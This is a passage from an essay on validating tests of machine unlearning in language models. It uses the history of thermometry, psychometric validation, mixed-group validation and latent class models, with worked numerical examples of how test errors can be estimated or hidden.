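Physicists can try to escape the circularity by calibrating the detector with a signal of known strength. Collins replied that calibration assumes the artificial signal is similar enough to the unknown one. In unlearning research, facts about invented authors serve as the artificial signal. Researchers know which models learned these facts, so they can check whether a test finds them. To use the test on virology, they must assume that a model stores a large, connected field of knowledge much as it stores a fictional author's birthday. Lee and colleagues evaluated UDS only on TOFU and recommend trying it on other benchmarks, including WMDP.

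### Better measures from rough ones

Cronbach and Meehl gave a different answer thirty years before Collins's book. They argued that an investigator may begin with a poor criterion and end with a better measure. People first judged temperature by touch. The expansion of mercury agreed with touch well enough to be worth studying, and it then proved to have other advantages. Different observers read the same value, samples of one material melted at nearly the same reading, and the readings had a simple relation to the pressure of a gas. Later, kinetic theory explained why mercury expands with heat. By then, people trusted the thermometer over touch when the two disagreed.

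Intelligence tests developed in a similar way. Psychologists first valued Binet's scale because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' opinions. They had discarded measures that did not, such as reaction time. But by 1955, if three teachers complained that a child with an IQ of 135 was stupid, Cronbach and Meehl would trust the score and look for whatever had affected the child's schoolwork or the teachers' judgement.

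The philosopher and historian Hasok Chang examined the measurement of temperature in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). To check that mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter, a physicist seems to need the true temperature, which is what the thermometer was supposed to provide. In the 1840s Victor Regnault avoided this problem by comparing thermometers of the same type with each other. At high temperatures, mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass gave different readings, while air thermometers filled to different densities agreed much better. Regnault could tell that the mercury thermometers were not all right without knowing the true temperature. Chang calls the general process of using an imperfect standard to build a better one that can correct it epistemic iteration.

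Step-by-step improvement differs from a circular definition because each step can produce a conflict that forces a correction. Mercury thermometer readings could have conflicted with touch from the start, and readings from different mercury thermometers did conflict with one another. A circular definition rules out such conflicts, because a label taken from a model's score always matches that score.

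In research on unlearning, a second test has already led to some useful corrections. Low multiple-choice scores suggested that O'Brien and colleagues' circuit-broken models lacked the tested knowledge, but retraining contradicted this. Retraining also showed that the classification of some models as unlearned, based on Truth Ratio, was weak. Both corrections required researchers to run a check that could contradict the label, and then to give up the label instead of explaining the result away.

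A disagreement between two tests does not show which one is wrong. Cronbach and Meehl point out that when two tests of one construct fail to correlate, the fault may lie in either test or in the construct. Freiesleben makes the same point about benchmarks and expected relations, and suggests that the benchmark should often be doubted first, since its designers have so little experience with validation. Further evidence can narrow the choice. Suppose an unlearned model scores near chance on WMDP but explains the same facts correctly in writing. It is unlikely to have guessed those explanations, so the multiple-choice score is more likely to be wrong. If the model instead scores well on WMDP but writes nonsense, an analysis of which options it chose might show that it was using their length to pick answers.

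### When membership stays uncertain

Statisticians have developed methods for cases where group membership is uncertain. In one of these, mixed-group validation, researchers know only roughly what share of each group has the property. *A Description of Mixed Group Validation* (Jewsbury and Bowden, 2014) explains that this method, unlike known-groups validation, does not need a perfect criterion.

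Suppose a developer supplies two batches of 50 models. It says that 80% of the models in the first batch and 20% in the second lack hazardous knowledge, but refuses to identify them. For a batch in which a share b lacks the knowledge, the expected share of low scores is

b · a + (1 − b) · f

where a is the chance that an ignorant model scores low and f is the chance that a knowledgeable one does. If 74% of the first batch and 26% of the second score low, then

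a − f = (0.74 − 0.26) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.80

Substituting this into the equation for the second batch gives f = 0.10 and a = 0.90. The researcher has estimated how well the test works without knowing the status of any single model.

This method is less precise than validation with known groups. The standard error of a − f is about 15 percentage points here, compared with 6 for two batches of 50 whose members the researcher knew for certain. *A Description of Mixed Group Validation* concludes that the method always has the wider margin of error and works best when its groups are close to known groups.

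The method also depends on the shares being right. If the true shares were 70% and 30%, the same test would produce low scores in 66% and 34% of the batches, and the researcher would wrongly estimate a at 0.77 and f at 0.23. Both estimates look plausible. If the true shares were 95% and 5%, she would estimate a at 1.10, which is impossible, so she would know something was wrong. This fits Jewsbury and Bowden's finding that researchers may detect broken assumptions only in severe cases. *Man vs ModelofMan* observes that the method stops being useful when nobody knows the shares. Jewsbury and Bowden noted in an earlier paper, *Considerations Underlying the Use of Mixed Group Validation* (2013), that the research designs best suited to the method had not been thoroughly explored.

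Latent class models also estimate the shares. They suit the situation Meehl describes in *Detecting Latent Clinical Taxa by Fallible Quantitative Indicators Lacking an Accepted Criterion*, where investigators suspect that their subjects fall into distinct classes but have no powerful way to sort them. Doctors first describing a new disease, for instance, may have little more than a list of signs. Psychiatrists similarly have no perfect standard for checking a diagnosis, and *Measuring diagnostic accuracy in the absence of a "gold standard"* recommends that they estimate its accuracy by other means.

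Three tests that each give a high or a low result can produce eight patterns of results, whose frequencies provide seven independent numbers. The seven unknowns are the share of ignorant models and the values of a and f for each test. A researcher can therefore solve for all of them if the tests err independently within each class. Among models that have the knowledge, for example, a wrong result on one test must not make a wrong result on another more likely.

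Unlearned models can easily violate this condition. Suppose that 100 of 200 treated models have lost their knowledge and 100 have kept it, but the treatment has ruined multiple-choice answering in 30 of the models that kept it. Two of the three tests are multiple choice, and those 30 models always score low on them. The third test is open-ended and is unaffected. Apart from that, each test gives the right result 90% of the time, independently of the others. The table compares the truth with the latent class solution for the expected frequencies.

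| | Truth | Latent class estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Models that lack the knowledge | 50% | 69% |
| Ignorant models that score low on each multiple-choice test | 90% | 90% |
| Knowledgeable models that score low on each multiple-choice test | 37% | 5% |
| Ignorant models that score low on the open-ended test | 90% | 68% |
| Knowledgeable models that score low on the open-ended test | 10% | 10% |

Because the two faulty tests agree about the 30 damaged models, the calculation counts most of these models as ignorant and treats the open-ended test's correct results as mistakes. The estimates reproduce the frequencies of all eight patterns exactly, so no measure of fit would reveal the error. Adding more models would make the estimates more precise without correcting them.

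A fourth test would help if its format differed from the others. There would then be 15 independent frequencies and only nine unknowns, so the statistical model might visibly fail to fit the data. A third multiple-choice test would repeat the error that the first two share. The researcher could also include some AI models whose status she already knew, such as models that engineers had trained to fail multiple-choice questions about facts they could still explain. If those models scored low on both multiple-choice tests, she would have direct evidence that the two tests make the same mistake.
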